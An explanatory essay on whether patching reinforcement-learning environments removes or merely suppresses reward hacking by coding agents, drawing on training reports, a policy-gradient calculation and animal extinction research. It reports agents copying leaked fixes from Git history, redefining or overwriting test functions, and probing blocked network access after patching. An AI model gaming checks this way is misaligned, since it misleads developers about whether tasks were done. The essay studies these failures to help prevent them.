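# Does patching a training environment remove an unwanted agent behavior or only suppress it?

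## What a patch is, and what would count as removal

Developers train many AI agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task in a software environment, an automatic check scores the attempt, and training makes behavior that led to a high score more likely. Sometimes an agent finds an exploit, which is a way to earn reward without doing the intended task. Developers who notice an exploit usually patch the environment and keep training. A patch is a change to the training environment that makes the exploit impossible, unrewarded or penalized. It clearly changes what the agent can gain from then on, but its effect on the behavior the agent has already learned is much less clear. The patch may remove that behavior or only suppress it, in which case it could return when the agent works in a different environment.

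Coding agents provide well-documented cases. A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it run commands, read the results and act again. In a typical training task, developers restore an open-source project to a version from before its maintainers fixed a bug, then ask the agent to fix it. The reward is 1 if the repaired code passes hidden tests and 0 if it fails. Git stores the project's successive versions, so if the developers restore the old files but leave the later history in the folder, the agent can read the maintainers' own fix. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that users of SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark built from such tasks, found agents searching the Git history for these fixes.

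*MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026), a report on training one model on several kinds of task at once, describes the model copying existing solutions. On a task from the web framework Django, the model ran `git show`, a command that prints a stored change, retrieved the fix, edited the target function and checked the result. In a second environment, CodeWorld, where the agent must write whole features from a product description, it copied finished code from leftover build folders. During one early run, copying occurred in 12.33% of all CodeWorld attempts but in 42.84% of those that earned reward, which training would reinforce. The team then removed the revealing Git history, the build leftovers, the installed copies of the target projects and the parallel source folders. It also restored the test files before scoring so that the agent could not pass by editing them. *MACO-RL*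 reports no test of whether the agent still looked for finished code elsewhere.

Xiaomi's developers had to repair their environments more than once. In January 2026 the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) described the same Git leak and a repair like the one the benchmark's maintainers recommended. It also reported that repeated checks found no reward hacking in the company's model. By October the report on its successor, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), listed several other ways to get a published fix. An agent working on an old version of the testing tool pytest installed a newer release and read the corrected source. Others downloaded the current file from the project's website, copied the whole up-to-date project, or read the discussion under the original bug ticket.

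This time the developers deleted all Git history after the starting point, cleared logs and caches that could hold the answer, and cut off the network. They then had a separate "hack agent" attack the repaired environments, starting from known exploits. It found many routes that they had not seen in training. They cleaned up the environments and ran it again, and it found more. They repeated this until it could no longer find a working exploit in any environment. During training, a grading model inspected attempts and set the reward to zero wherever it confirmed that the agent had relied on a leaked answer. The logged share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout.

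An empty search is evidence only about the exploits that the searcher is able to find. SWE-bench Pro V2, another benchmark of coding tasks, came out after a 404-hour repair, and *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) still reports a hack on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. One program that passed was supposed to rewrite search queries and consisted of a table of the 16 queries in the tests. (Language models, not people, judged which passing programs were wrong.)

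### Policies, training and reward hacking

A language model's behavior comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. An agent's weights determine its policy, which is the probability that it takes each action in each situation. Faced with a puzzling bug, an agent might open the relevant file nine times in ten and search the Git history one time in a hundred. Reinforcement learning shifts these probabilities toward the actions in high-scoring attempts. Nobody has to show the agent these actions first. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026) describes simple algorithms that found high-scoring behaviors more or less by accident, which training then reinforced.

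Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. It includes reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. A behavior that starts in reinforcement learning can spread through supervised fine-tuning. MIRI retells an episode at OpenAI in which a reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality happened to favor mentions of goblins. Models trained on that reward mentioned goblins more, and so did later models that OpenAI fine-tuned on their outputs. Correcting the reward at that stage would not have removed the goblins already in the fine-tuning data.

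Reward hacking means earning reward through an exploit, whether or not the agent intends to deceive. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that the agent is often optimizing its objective exactly as the developers specified it, but the specification does not match what they wanted. What counts as reward hacking therefore depends on the intended task. In *Coding or Cheating?*, a study of coding models, Gui (2026) counts a routine look through the full project history as honest work, because engineers do that every day, and also excuses a model that remembers the fix from its earlier training. Searching Git's raw storage for a deleted commit (a saved version of the project) that contains the answer counts as hacking.

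### Three ways to patch an exploit

Some patches make the exploit impossible. For example, if a patch deletes the later commits and blocks network access, no command can retrieve the maintainers' fix. The agent can still search for it, and a failed search may do little more than waste time.

Other patches leave the exploit possible but give it no reward. Xiaomi's grading model, for example, gives zero reward to an agent that finds a leaked answer, even if the agent passes every test. This kind of patch depends on detection, because an exploit that the grader misses still earns full reward.

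A penalty deducts reward for the exploit, but in practice this can differ little from giving zero reward. Xiaomi trained with GRPO, which scores each attempt against the average of a group of attempts at the same task, so a zero already counts against an attempt whenever another in its group succeeds. Like zero reward, a penalty can only be applied to exploits that are detected. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), penalizing or filtering out reward hacking minimized the hacking that the monitor could detect but left high rates of the hacking that it could not.

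The size of a penalty also matters. Zhang and colleagues' grader for office tasks was too lenient about malformed commands, a fault that was not quite an exploit. One attempt earned the full reward although the software had rejected its commands 90 times in 144 turns. Two training steps later, every office attempt in the batch contained such errors. The team went back to an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, and deducted 0.1 per error, with a minimum reward of zero, but training deteriorated again. They went back once more and shortened the attempts, with the same result. Training stayed stable, for the hundred steps they report, only after they began ending each attempt at the first malformed command with zero reward.

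Returning to a checkpoint makes it harder to draw a lesson about removal, because it discards whatever the model learned after that point. The stable final run therefore started from weights that had not been through the latest collapse. A patch alone leaves the weights unchanged and relies on further training to change them.

### Four senses of "removed"

Suppose an agent has learned to fetch fixes from later commits in the Git history, and the developers delete those commits. Before any further training, the agent's weights are unchanged. The exploit's success rate is zero in the repaired environment, but the agent would behave exactly as before in an unrepaired copy. Whether the behavior is "removed" therefore depends on the measurement, and at least four are possible.

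| The behavior is removed if it is... | Measurement |
|---|---|
| absent in the patched environment | Count the agent's attempts at the exploit, as well as its successes, after training there. |
| absent in other contexts | Change the prompt, tools or tasks, or reopen the loophole, and count attempts without training the agent further. |
| no faster to relearn | Reopen the loophole, resume training, and compare the agent with a similar model that never learned the exploit. |
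| without trace in the weights | Look inside the model for anything left over from learning the exploit, again compared with a model that never learned it. |

Attempts should be counted as well as successes because a patch that makes an exploit impossible guarantees zero successes, whether or not the agent has unlearned it. The comparison model is needed because a model may try an exploit that its training never rewarded. *SWE-Master* (2026) blocked such Git commands, with a warning, throughout its coding agent's training. It then allowed Git in testing on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and identified Git hacking in 51 samples from the version trained only with supervised fine-tuning, and in 28 from the version that also had reinforcement learning. Because the patch was in place from the start, these figures cannot show a rewarded habit coming back. They do show that good behavior under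 a block is a poor guide to behavior without it, and they give an idea of how much hacking to expect from a model that this training never rewarded for it.

Gui comes closest to testing a patched model in a new setting. The study gave eight models, plus Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline, 20 hard tasks from the Linux kernel, FFmpeg and LLVM, with three runs each. The environment had no network access and no later commit history, so it contained no fix to find, but nearly every model looked for one. On one FFmpeg task, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, one of the two models trained in Xiaomi's patched environments, tried to fetch the current source over the network, probed the blocked connection and then searched the whole filesystem. On an LLVM task, it listed commits that no branch pointed to any longer. Claude Opus 4.8 showed a suspect pattern on only one task, a build failure for which querying the installed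 packages is ordinary engineering.

Gui's figure is only loosely comparable with Xiaomi's. Xiaomi's "below 2%" counts attempts that demonstrably relied on a leaked answer, while Gui counts searches that found nothing, which Xiaomi's log may have missed. Xiaomi's training tasks also explicitly told agents not to retrieve existing solutions. In *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026), Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues found that a similar instruction, to build original solutions, drastically reduced exploits, though they warn that an instruction cannot replace a sealed environment. Gui thinks models learned to search as a shortcut in leaky training environments, which is plausible, but Gui's study did not observe or vary any model's training. The comparison supports only the narrower claim that a very low rate of confirmed hacking in a repaired training environment is compatible with frequent attempts elsewhere.

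A more controlled result shows how much behavior can differ between two contexts with the same weights. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained two small models on arithmetic puzzles, using a prompt that included instructions for making the checking function accept any answer. The models used this loophole at rates near 100%, but almost never did when the instructions were removed from the prompt at test time. Someone who tested only with the shorter prompt would have concluded that the behavior was absent.

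Two agents can relearn an exploit at different rates even if neither tries it during testing. Suppose one agent would search for the leaked fix once in 10,000 attempts at a task, and the other once in 10 billion. A test of 500 tasks will very probably record no searches by either. If the loophole were reopened and training resumed at the scale of MiMo-V2.6, which used about 25,000 attempts per training step, the first agent would find the exploit two or three times in a typical step and be rewarded for it. The second would practically never find it. If the first agent's higher probability comes from earlier training on the exploit, the patch has left it with a head start that counting searches was unlikely to reveal.

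A trace in the weights may not show in behavior, and it can be broader than the exploit that produced it. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* presents a method meant to steer the learning of reward hacking into a separate adapter, a small set of added weights that developers can leave out when they deploy the model. What that adapter learned in one environment sometimes carried over to other types of reward hacking in other environments. Similarly, an agent that learned to read fixes out of Git may also have learned a more general tendency to look for answers instead of working them out, and deleting the Git history does not address that tendency.

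There are three views of what further training in the patched environment does. The first is that it suppresses the behavior, teaching the agent not to use the exploit under the new conditions while leaving the old learning in place. Similarly, an animal's response can fade when its reward stops (extinction) and come back in a different setting (renewal). The second view is that training can erase the old learning, leaving the agent no closer to the exploit than a model that never encountered it. The third is that the patch redirects the agent to another exploit, because the agent is still being trained to earn reward. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) gives an example from simulated rule systems, including pharmaceutical patents and credit cards. Over 100 rounds of patching, many of the new rules blocked only the visible form of an exploit, and later outputs often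 kept the same underlying exploit while adapting to the new wording.

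## What a patch changes in the agent's policy

For a very simple agent, a short calculation shows how fast a patch reduces an exploit and how fast the exploit returns if the loophole reopens. This agent has no hidden store of old habits, so its relearning speed is a useful baseline. If a real agent relearns no faster, its relearning speed is no reason to think an old habit survived the patch.

### A policy with two actions

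Suppose the agent can do only two things with a task. It uses the exploit with probability p, or works honestly with probability 1 − p. One adjustable number, the score z, sets p through the logistic function:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score of 0 gives an exploit rate of 50%. A score of −4.6 gives 1%, and −7.0 gives 0.09%.

GRPO is a policy-gradient method, which means that it changes the weights in the direction that raises the average reward. The average reward here is p times the reward for the exploit, plus 1 − p times the average reward for honest work. Differentiating this with respect to z gives the expected speed of learning:

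change in z per step = learning rate × p(1 − p) × (exploit reward − honest reward)

The developers choose the learning rate, a constant that scales every step. The reward difference sets the step's direction. While the loophole earns more reward than doing the task as intended, the difference is positive and p rises. If a patch makes the difference negative, p falls.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is 50% and shrinks toward zero as p approaches 0% or 100%. It contains p because the agent learns from its own attempts, and an agent that rarely tries the exploit produces little evidence about it. It contains 1 − p because an agent that almost always exploits has few honest attempts for comparison. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) derives the same factor to explain why reinforcement learning often stalls. In supervised learning, where the trainer supplies the right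 answer, the paper gets only 1 − p, where p is the probability of the answer being taught. This factor is close to its maximum when p is small, so an agent can learn a rare action quickly from examples even though it learns the same action slowly from reward.

### How long learning and unlearning take

*Steering RL Training*, a study posted in December 2025, provides realistic starting and end points. It trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on programming problems from LeetCode. The environment scored each solution by calling a function named `run_tests()`. If the model's solution defined its own `run_tests()`, that version replaced the real one. The prompt mentioned the function's name but did not point out the loophole.

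Before training, the model used or tried this exploit 0.09% of the time. With the loophole open, hacks outnumbered correct solutions after about 80 to 100 training steps. After the full 200 steps, the model hacked in about 79% of test attempts, even though the tests used other names for the function. A comparison model that trained without the loophole stayed near 0%.

The calculation needs a unit of training, and the convenient one is 1 divided by the product of the learning rate and the size of the reward difference. The training needed to move between two scores is then the difference between the values of 2z + e^z − e^(−z) at those scores. For a patch that exactly reverses the reward difference, this gives:

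| Fall in the exploit rate | Units of training |
|---|---|
| 79% to 50% | 6 |
| 50% to 10% | 13 |
| 10% to 1% | 95 |
| 1% to 0.09% | 1,016 |

Cutting the exploit rate from 79% to 1% takes about 114 units of training, and getting it back to 0.09% takes about 1,130 in total. Developers would see the rate drop to 1% in the first tenth of that training and then hardly move. At low rates, each tenfold cut takes about ten times as much training as the one before. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves a related result for a repeated choice among any number of actions. It shows that the shortfall from the best possible reward shrinks in inverse proportion to training time, at a speed that depends on the probability of the best action.

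If the loophole reopens, the agent travels the same path in the other direction. It needs 114 units to get from 1% back to 79%, whereas learning the exploit for the first time, from 0.09%, took 1,130. Relearning is about ten times faster, although the agent consists of a single number and remembers nothing else. The patch simply stopped at a rate about eleven times the original one. Had the developers continued to 0.09%, relearning would have taken exactly as long as first learning. (The 0.09% includes unsuccessful attempts at the exploit, and the matching figure after training is about 93%. Using it lowers the ratio from ten to nine.)

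Fast relearning is therefore weak evidence that the old habit survived in hidden form. A fair test would compare the patched model with one that never learned the exploit but is equally likely to try it when retraining begins.

The gap between first learning and relearning also depends on the kind of retraining. If the exploit is brought back by supervised fine-tuning on examples of it, the speed depends only on 1 − p. In units of 1 divided by the learning rate, relearning from 1% to 79% takes 9.7 units, and first learning from 0.09% to 79% takes 12.1, only a quarter longer. If measured relearning curves showed a much larger gap under supervised fine-tuning, a leftover probability of 1% would not explain it.

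### How accurate the factor of ten is

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) offers a rough check. In each run, the company trained a small Llama model to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded a different word. The last column below shows the two-action formula, scaled to match the measured result for the word that started at 7.81%.

| Word | Starting rate | Measured steps to 50% | Steps by the formula |
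|---|---|---|---|
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 47 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 147 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 | 220 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 421 |

Rarer words took longer, but not by as much as the formula predicts. "Tuesday" started about ten times rarer than "midnight" and needed between five and six times as many steps (it stood at 47.7% at step 100), while the formula predicts nine times as many. The comparison is loose because the words also differ in how naturally they fit a forest story.

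The gap probably has several causes. GRPO usually divides each attempt's advantage (its reward minus the group's average) by the spread of rewards in the group, which magnifies a rare success. With this step included, the calculated ratio between first learning and relearning is about eight for groups of 16 and about three for very large groups. Common optimizers such as AdamW also rescale each update by the recent size of the gradients, so a tenfold smaller gradient does not mean a tenfold smaller step.

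Many training setups also include a KL penalty, which discourages the agent's policy from drifting away from a reference model. If the reference is the original model, the penalty helps a patch by pulling the exploit rate back toward 0.09%, but if the reference is a model that has already learned the exploit, the penalty works against the patch by pulling the rate toward that model's higher rate.

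Starting probability alone does not determine how soon a model comes to hack regularly, either. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs, most of them with the same `run_tests()` loophole, and measured the first step at which at least half of the attempts were hacks. Models with a higher starting rate did not always reach that threshold sooner, and runs with identical settings reached it at different times. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem also affected the timing. The factor of ten is best read as showing that leftover probability can account for a large speed-up, but it does not predict the speed-up in any particular run.

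Two actions and a fixed reward difference are also a drastic simplification. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave two small models permission to overwrite the tests that scored their code. At first the models overwrote them with real tests, which their own solutions failed. This earned little reward, and after about ten steps they began solving the problems honestly. From about step 25 they went back to overwriting the tests, this time with print statements that could not fail. The reward difference had changed sign because the models had found a better version of the exploit, although nobody had changed the environment.

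Wu and Tang also varied how much reward honest work could earn. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never went back to the exploit, but Llama-3.2-3B still did. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count in each update, both models went back to the exploit sooner. An exploit's decline can therefore depend on how much reward the agent can earn honestly.

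### What a group of attempts can teach

The formula describes average behavior, but training uses samples. The chance that a group of 16 attempts contains at least one exploit is 1 − (1 − p)^16, which is 15% when p is 1% and 1.4% when p is 0.09%. In the two-action model, a group without an exploit leaves z unchanged, whatever rewards its honest attempts earned.

A larger batch helps somewhat. *Steering RL Training* used 256 attempts per step, in groups of 16. At an exploit rate of 1%, about 92% of steps would contain at least one exploit, but at 0.09%, only 21% would. As the exploit becomes rarer, training has fewer chances to discourage it. Animal training has the same limit, since a rat must make a response without reward to learn to withhold it.

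Even a group that contains an exploit may have no effect on the weights, because if all 16 attempts earn the same reward, none differs from the group's average. *DAPO* (2025), a reinforcement learning system for language models, discards groups in which every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, and keeps sampling until it has filled the batch with groups that contain both successes and failures.

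Such groups can be very common. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics problems in groups of four attempts. In one logged run, all four attempts failed in 55% of the groups and all four succeeded in another 14.5%. In a separate measurement at the start of training, the model never solved 57.5% of the problems. These runs had no loophole, but they show how often all the attempts in a group can receive the same reward.

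When a patch leaves an exploit possible but unrewarded, GRPO can discourage the exploit only if another attempt in the same group succeeds. On a task the agent never solves honestly, every attempt earns zero, so GRPO doesn't discourage the exploit at all. If the agent solves a task honestly 20% of the time, then with groups of 16, at least one of the other 15 attempts will succeed in 96% of groups. If it solves the task 1% of the time, that happens in only 14% of groups. Even when another attempt succeeds, GRPO penalizes the exploit no more than an honest failure.

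To remedy uninformative groups, Nie and colleagues propose scoring every success +1 and every failure −1, regardless of the rest of the group. With groups of four, this raised the model's accuracy on the mathematics test from 28.4% to 73.8%. It would not fix the unrewarded exploit on a task the agent can't solve, because it penalizes the exploit and the honest failure equally. The reward difference in the original equation is zero on such a task, so no method that learns only from reward can learn a preference for honesty from it.

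Exploits also tend to take hold on hard tasks. In another of Prime Intellect's experiments, the model wrote short texts under a list of rules, again with a secret bonus for one word. The word reached 50% after 38 steps when the model had to satisfy every rule to earn the open reward, which it almost never did. It took 58 steps when the model got credit for each rule it satisfied. An exploit that is no longer rewarded may therefore be hardest to unlearn on the same tasks that encouraged the model to learn it.

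Relearning the exploit is not limited in this way. If the loophole reopens and one attempt out of 16 exploits it while the others fail, DAPO's filter keeps the group because its rewards are mixed, whereas a group in which the exploit also failed had no effect on the weights. After GRPO's usual scaling, the successful exploit gets an advantage of +3.9 and each failure about −0.26, so the update strongly reinforces the exploit.

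### Comparing the three patches

The reward rule that Deng and colleagues used makes the difference between patches concrete. Code that compiles earns 0.5 points, and it earns another 3 if it passes either the real tests or the check that the loophole substitutes for them. Suppose that all attempts compile. An agent that solves the problem in 20% of its honest attempts then averages 1.1 points for honest work, and one that never solves it gets 0.5. The exploit's advantage over honest work is:

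| Treatment of the exploit | Agent that solves 20% | Agent that solves none |
|---|---|---|
| Loophole open | +2.4 | +3.0 |
| No reward for passing tests | −0.6 | 0 |
| No reward for passing tests, and a 1-point penalty | −1.6 | −1.0 |

For the agent that solves 20%, removing the reward pushes the exploit down only a quarter as hard as the open loophole pushed it up, so unlearning would take four times as long as in the earlier calculation. The ratio of ten between first learning and relearning would stay the same, because both happen with the loophole open.

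A penalty that brings the exploit's total reward below zero makes it worse than an honest failure, so the agent has a reason to avoid it even on tasks it cannot solve. Leaving the exploit unrewarded does not give the agent that reason. Whether a penalty does so depends on how the developers define it. *Steering RL Training* set its penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution, which cancels what the exploit earned and leaves only the small reward for correct formatting, so it belongs in the second row of the table, not the third.

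With perfect detection, this was still enough to keep hacking near 0%. When the researchers made the detector wrong 10% of the time, one of the three runs learned the exploit, and the average hacking rate was 15%. Under Deng and colleagues' reward values, an exploit that escapes detection 10% of the time averages 0.8 points, while an honest failure gets at most 0.5, so exploiting still yielded more reward on problems the model could not solve. These penalties were in place from the first step, so the results are about preventing a model from learning an exploit. Removing one that the model already uses 79% of the time could be harder.

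### When the exploit is impossible

A patch that makes the exploit impossible raises a different problem. Once developers have deleted the later commits from every training task, the agent never again works in a folder that contains them, so training has no attempts there to reward or discourage. In the equation, there is no update to the probability that the agent would copy a fix it could find.

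If a failed search takes time the agent needed to fix the bug, the agent earns less reward and training discourages the search. If the agent fixes the bug anyway, it earns full reward, and training reinforces the search along with the fix.

*Steering RL Training* found a similar pattern. Its models replaced the test function in another 14% of test attempts even though their solutions were correct. The researchers also tried screening, which drops every detected hack from the update so that it brings neither reward nor penalty. Even with perfect detection, hacking gradually rose to 0.9%, and attempts to replace the test function became more common. The study suggests that behaviors correlated with hacking stayed in the training data and indirectly promoted hacking. Screening differs from closing a loophole, but in both cases training never directly discourages a successful exploit.

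Any change in how the agent behaves in unrepaired folders must therefore come through weights that affect its behavior in both kinds of folder. Suppose the score z in each kind of folder is the sum of two weights, one specific to that kind and one common to both. Training in repaired folders changes their specific weight and the common weight equally, so the score in unrepaired folders moves half as far. If the agent starts out using the exploit 79% of the time in both, training that lowers the rate to 1% in repaired folders lowers it to 16% in unrepaired ones. Further training that lowers the rate to 0.09% in repaired folders still leaves it at 5.5% in unrepaired ones. With no common weight, the rate in unrepaired folders would remain at 79%.

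Schaul and colleagues use the same arrangement, except that their two situations call for opposite actions, so progress in one sets back the other. In a real network the overlap is unknown and could be more or less than half. It probably depends on how similar the two situations look to the agent, including whether the agent can tell from a repaired folder that the fix is missing before looking for it.

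Training on one task does affect behavior on others. Deng and colleagues used a statistical model of their runs to identify the programming problems on which rewarding a hack most increased hacking on other problems. Conversely, in *Countdown-Code*, a larger penalty for hacking on arithmetic puzzles reduced a model's hacking rate from 0.38 to 0.15 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and from 0.14 to 0.03 on another set from LeetCode. Those reductions came from penalizing hacks that the model carried out, and a patch that makes the exploit impossible leaves no such hacks to penalize.

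Developers can also supply the missing training directly. *MiMo-V2.6* describes how Xiaomi's team, after seeing early signs of reward hacking, created training examples from the cases it had found and added them to mid-training, a stage before reinforcement learning. These examples can cover situations that no longer occur in the repaired environments, but only for exploits the developers already know about.

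## The view that the behavior is only suppressed

Training that lowers the two-action agent's exploit rate overwrites whatever it learned before. Animals appear to retain more of their earlier learning. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food soon stops pressing if the food stops coming, but it often starts again, without new training, when the experimenter moves it to another chamber or leaves it alone for a few days. According to the review *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of pavlovian and instrumental extinction learning* (2021), extinction, the decline in a learned response when the reward stops, depends on new learning that inhibits the response and does not depend substantially on erasing the original learning. Animals express this new learning mainly in the context where they acquired it.

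If AI agents resemble animals in this respect, a patch teaches them a new lesson that applies in the repaired environment, while the earlier lesson still applies elsewhere. Each kind of patch has a rough counterpart in animal research. Leaving an exploit possible but unrewarded corresponds to ordinary extinction, in which the rat can still press the lever but no longer gets a reward. Penalizing the exploit corresponds to punishing the press, usually with a brief foot shock. Making the exploit impossible corresponds to removing the lever.

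### One response with two meanings

Much of this research comes from Mark Bouton's laboratory at the University of Vermont. Bouton (2002), in *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning*, compares an extinguished response to an ambiguous word. "Fire!" means one thing in a movie theater and another in a shooting gallery, and people who know both meanings use the surroundings to choose between them. Similarly, a rat first learns that pressing a lever brings food and later learns that it no longer does. It stores both lessons, and the context determines which one it retrieves. The context can be a chamber, a drug state, a mood, a recent event or the passage of time.

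This alone would not explain why the old behavior returns even in places where the animal never learned it. Bouton's answer is that animals usually carry the first thing they learn about a signal or an action over to new places, and treat the second as an exception that holds only where they learned it. Extinction is tied to its context because it comes second, not because it teaches an animal to hold back. When a signal has meant from the start that nothing will happen, animals carry that lesson to new places quite well.

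Bouton concludes that therapists should put more effort into prevention, because whatever a person learns first is the most stable. By the same reasoning, it would be better to close a loophole in a training environment before an agent finds it than to patch it afterward.

The return of a behavior is only indirect evidence that the original learning survived. Rescorla (1993), in *Inhibitory associations between S and R in extinction*, looked for the learning itself. Rescorla trained 16 rats to make four responses, each while its own signal was on. Two responses earned pellets and the other two earned sugar water. Rescorla then stopped rewarding one response, either pressing a lever or pulling a chain. Over six days, its rate fell from about nine times a minute to about once every two minutes.

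After some retraining with a third food to bring the response rate back up, Rescorla switched on the signals that belonged to other responses. The rats made the extinguished response more often when the signal stood for the food that response used to earn, and the difference was about as large as for a response that had never been extinguished. If extinction had destroyed the link between the response and its food, it should not have mattered which food a signal stood for. An experiment with 16 rats could have missed a partial loss, but the result is hard to reconcile with complete erasure.

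Rescorla also extinguished two responses in rats, one during a light and one during a noise. Afterward, the rats held back each response most during the signal that had accompanied its extinction. They had apparently learned not to make a particular response in a particular situation, and they could have learned this while still remembering what the response used to earn.

### Renewal in a different chamber

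The clearest experiments on lever pressing are in *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior* (Bouton, Todd and colleagues, 2011). They used 112 rats and a variable-interval 30-second schedule, meaning that after each pellet, an unpredictable wait averaging 30 seconds had to pass before another press could earn the next one. Rats on such a schedule press steadily because they can't tell when the next pellet is due. The chambers differed in smell and appearance. For example, one smelled of pine cleaner and had black diagonal stripes, while another smelled of lemon, had no stripes and had an uneven floor.

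In the first experiment, the rats had five half-hour training sessions in chamber A. They then had four half-hour extinction sessions, in which pressing earned nothing. Half of the rats had these sessions in A and the others had them in B. Each rat was then tested for ten minutes in each chamber, still without food. The later experiments varied this plan. The letters below name the chambers for training, extinction and test, in that order.

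| Experiment | Design | Rats that pressed more outside the extinction chamber |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABA | 16 of 16 |
| 1 | AAB | 16 of 16 |
| 2 | AAB, 4 extinction sessions | 13 of 16 |
| 2 | AAB, 12 extinction sessions | 14 of 16 |
| 3 | ABC | 15 of 16 |
| 4 | ABA | 16 of 16 |
| 4 | ABA, with extra time in A without a lever | 16 of 16 |

These counts don't show how widely the size of the effect varied. In the first experiment, the rats that returned to their training chamber pressed more than ten times as fast there as in the extinction chamber. The rats that had both training and extinction in A pressed only 67.2% faster in B. The increase in the ABC experiment was also small.

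The small effects in the AAB and ABC tests matter because ABA renewal alone could mean that the rats associated chamber A with food, which encouraged them to press there. In the AAB and ABC tests, the rats pressed more in a chamber where pressing had never earned them anything, which suggests that leaving the extinction chamber is enough to bring back some of the behavior. The fourth experiment tested the food association directly by giving one group extra time in A with no lever and no food. This should have weakened the association, but the group's renewal was just as strong.

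Tripling the number of extinction sessions made the rats press less in both chambers but did not detectably narrow the gap between them. Bouton reports a similar result for learned fear. Rats learned to fear a signal over eight trials and then received the signal 84 times without a shock. They stopped showing fear after about 20 of these trials, but the fear still returned in the original context. Bouton also describes an experiment in which rats learned to press for a mixture of heroin and cocaine over 10 sessions and then had 20 sessions without the drugs in a different chamber. Back in the original chamber, they pressed about as fast as they had at the beginning of extinction.

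An ordinary patch arguably resembles the AAB design most, because developers repair the environment in which the agent learned the exploit and later deploy the agent somewhere else. AAB renewal is the least dependable kind. In *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding* (2020), rats learned to expect alcohol or sugar water after a signal. In the ABA test, 19 of 23 rats responded more to the signal in the training context than in the extinction context, but the study found no AAB renewal. Three earlier studies of lever pressing also found none.

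One possible reason is that Bouton's rats had received free pellets in every chamber before training began, so even the "new" chamber was a place where they had eaten. Bouton and colleagues acknowledge this but think it mattered little, because extra time in A without food did not weaken renewal in their fourth experiment. However, that experiment tested only the ABA design. They also note that enough extinction can abolish AAB renewal of learned fear, which rats still showed after 72 extinction trials but not after 112. The evidence is therefore strong that an extinguished response returns in the context where the animal learned it, but much weaker that it returns in any new context.

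Renewal can restore the form of the old behavior as well as its rate. In *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats* (2026), rats had five levers in a row, and only the middle one earned food. During training, most of their presses on the wrong levers landed on the ones next to the middle. During extinction, they spread their presses more widely. Back in the training context, the old pattern returned briefly before the presses spread out again. The renewed pattern resembled the old one less in a second experiment, in which any of the levers could earn food.

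The pattern broke up again because pressing still earned nothing. Bouton and colleagues point out that relapse outside the laboratory is different because the behavior is still rewarded. A smoker who lights a cigarette after months without one gets nicotine, which can start the habit again. An agent can relapse in this self-reinforcing way if it keeps training in a leaky environment, but not if it is deployed with fixed weights.

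Renewal has also been observed in a simulated agent. In *Context-dependent extinction learning emerging from raw sensory inputs*, an agent that had learned a maze from camera images abruptly resumed its old route when the original context returned.

### Recovery in the same place

An extinguished response can also return in the place where it was extinguished. Bouton treats these cases as further forms of renewal, in which something other than the place has changed.

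A behavior that has stopped sometimes returns after a pause alone, which psychologists call spontaneous recovery. *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery* (Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which university students clicked a mouse to destroy enemy vehicles in a computer game. The students reached more than 100 clicks a minute, then slowed to fewer than 20 when clicking stopped working. After a 48-hour break they clicked more than 40 times a minute, although clicking still did nothing. On Bouton's account, the students had learned that clicking was useless at one particular time, and two days later they were in a different context.

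Reinstatement follows a new encounter with the original outcome. In a typical experiment, rats learn to fear a tone that comes before a shock, and they lose the fear when the tone comes many times without a shock. The experimenter then gives them a few shocks with no tone. When the rats next hear the tone, often a day later, they fear it again. In Bouton's laboratory, the fear returned only if the rats had received the extra shocks in the chamber where they later heard the tone, so they seem to have learned that this chamber was dangerous again.

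*Dopamine and Calcium Dynamics in the Nucleus Accumbens Core during Food Seeking* (2026) reports a related test with food. Rats learned to press a lever for two pellets that arrived with a four-second light. After six extinction sessions, with neither pellets nor light, the experimenters showed them the light once and then let each press turn it on. The rats pressed more than on the last day of extinction (p = 0.0125). Pressing had an effect again, and the light may have been rewarding in itself, so this is not pure reinstatement.

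In resurgence, the response returns because a newer alternative has stopped earning rewards. *Context change explains resurgence after the extinction of operant behavior* (Trask, Schepers and Bouton, 2015) describes the usual design. A rat first earns food with one lever. Then that lever stops producing food, and a second lever produces it instead. When the second lever also stops producing food, the rat goes back to the first. Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues report an experiment in which people pressed on-screen buttons for points they could exchange for money. They pressed the first button more than 100 times a minute while it earned points and stopped completely once only the second one did. When neither button earned points, they returned to the first at about 40 presses a minute.

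An agent in a patched environment also has a rewarded alternative, which is doing the task honestly. When the tasks become too hard, honest work is no longer rewarded, and if resurgence occurs, the agent would then try the old exploit again. Long practice at the alternative may not prevent this. Trask and colleagues cite an experiment in which rats had 4, 12 or 36 sessions with the second lever, and the first response resurged equally in each group.

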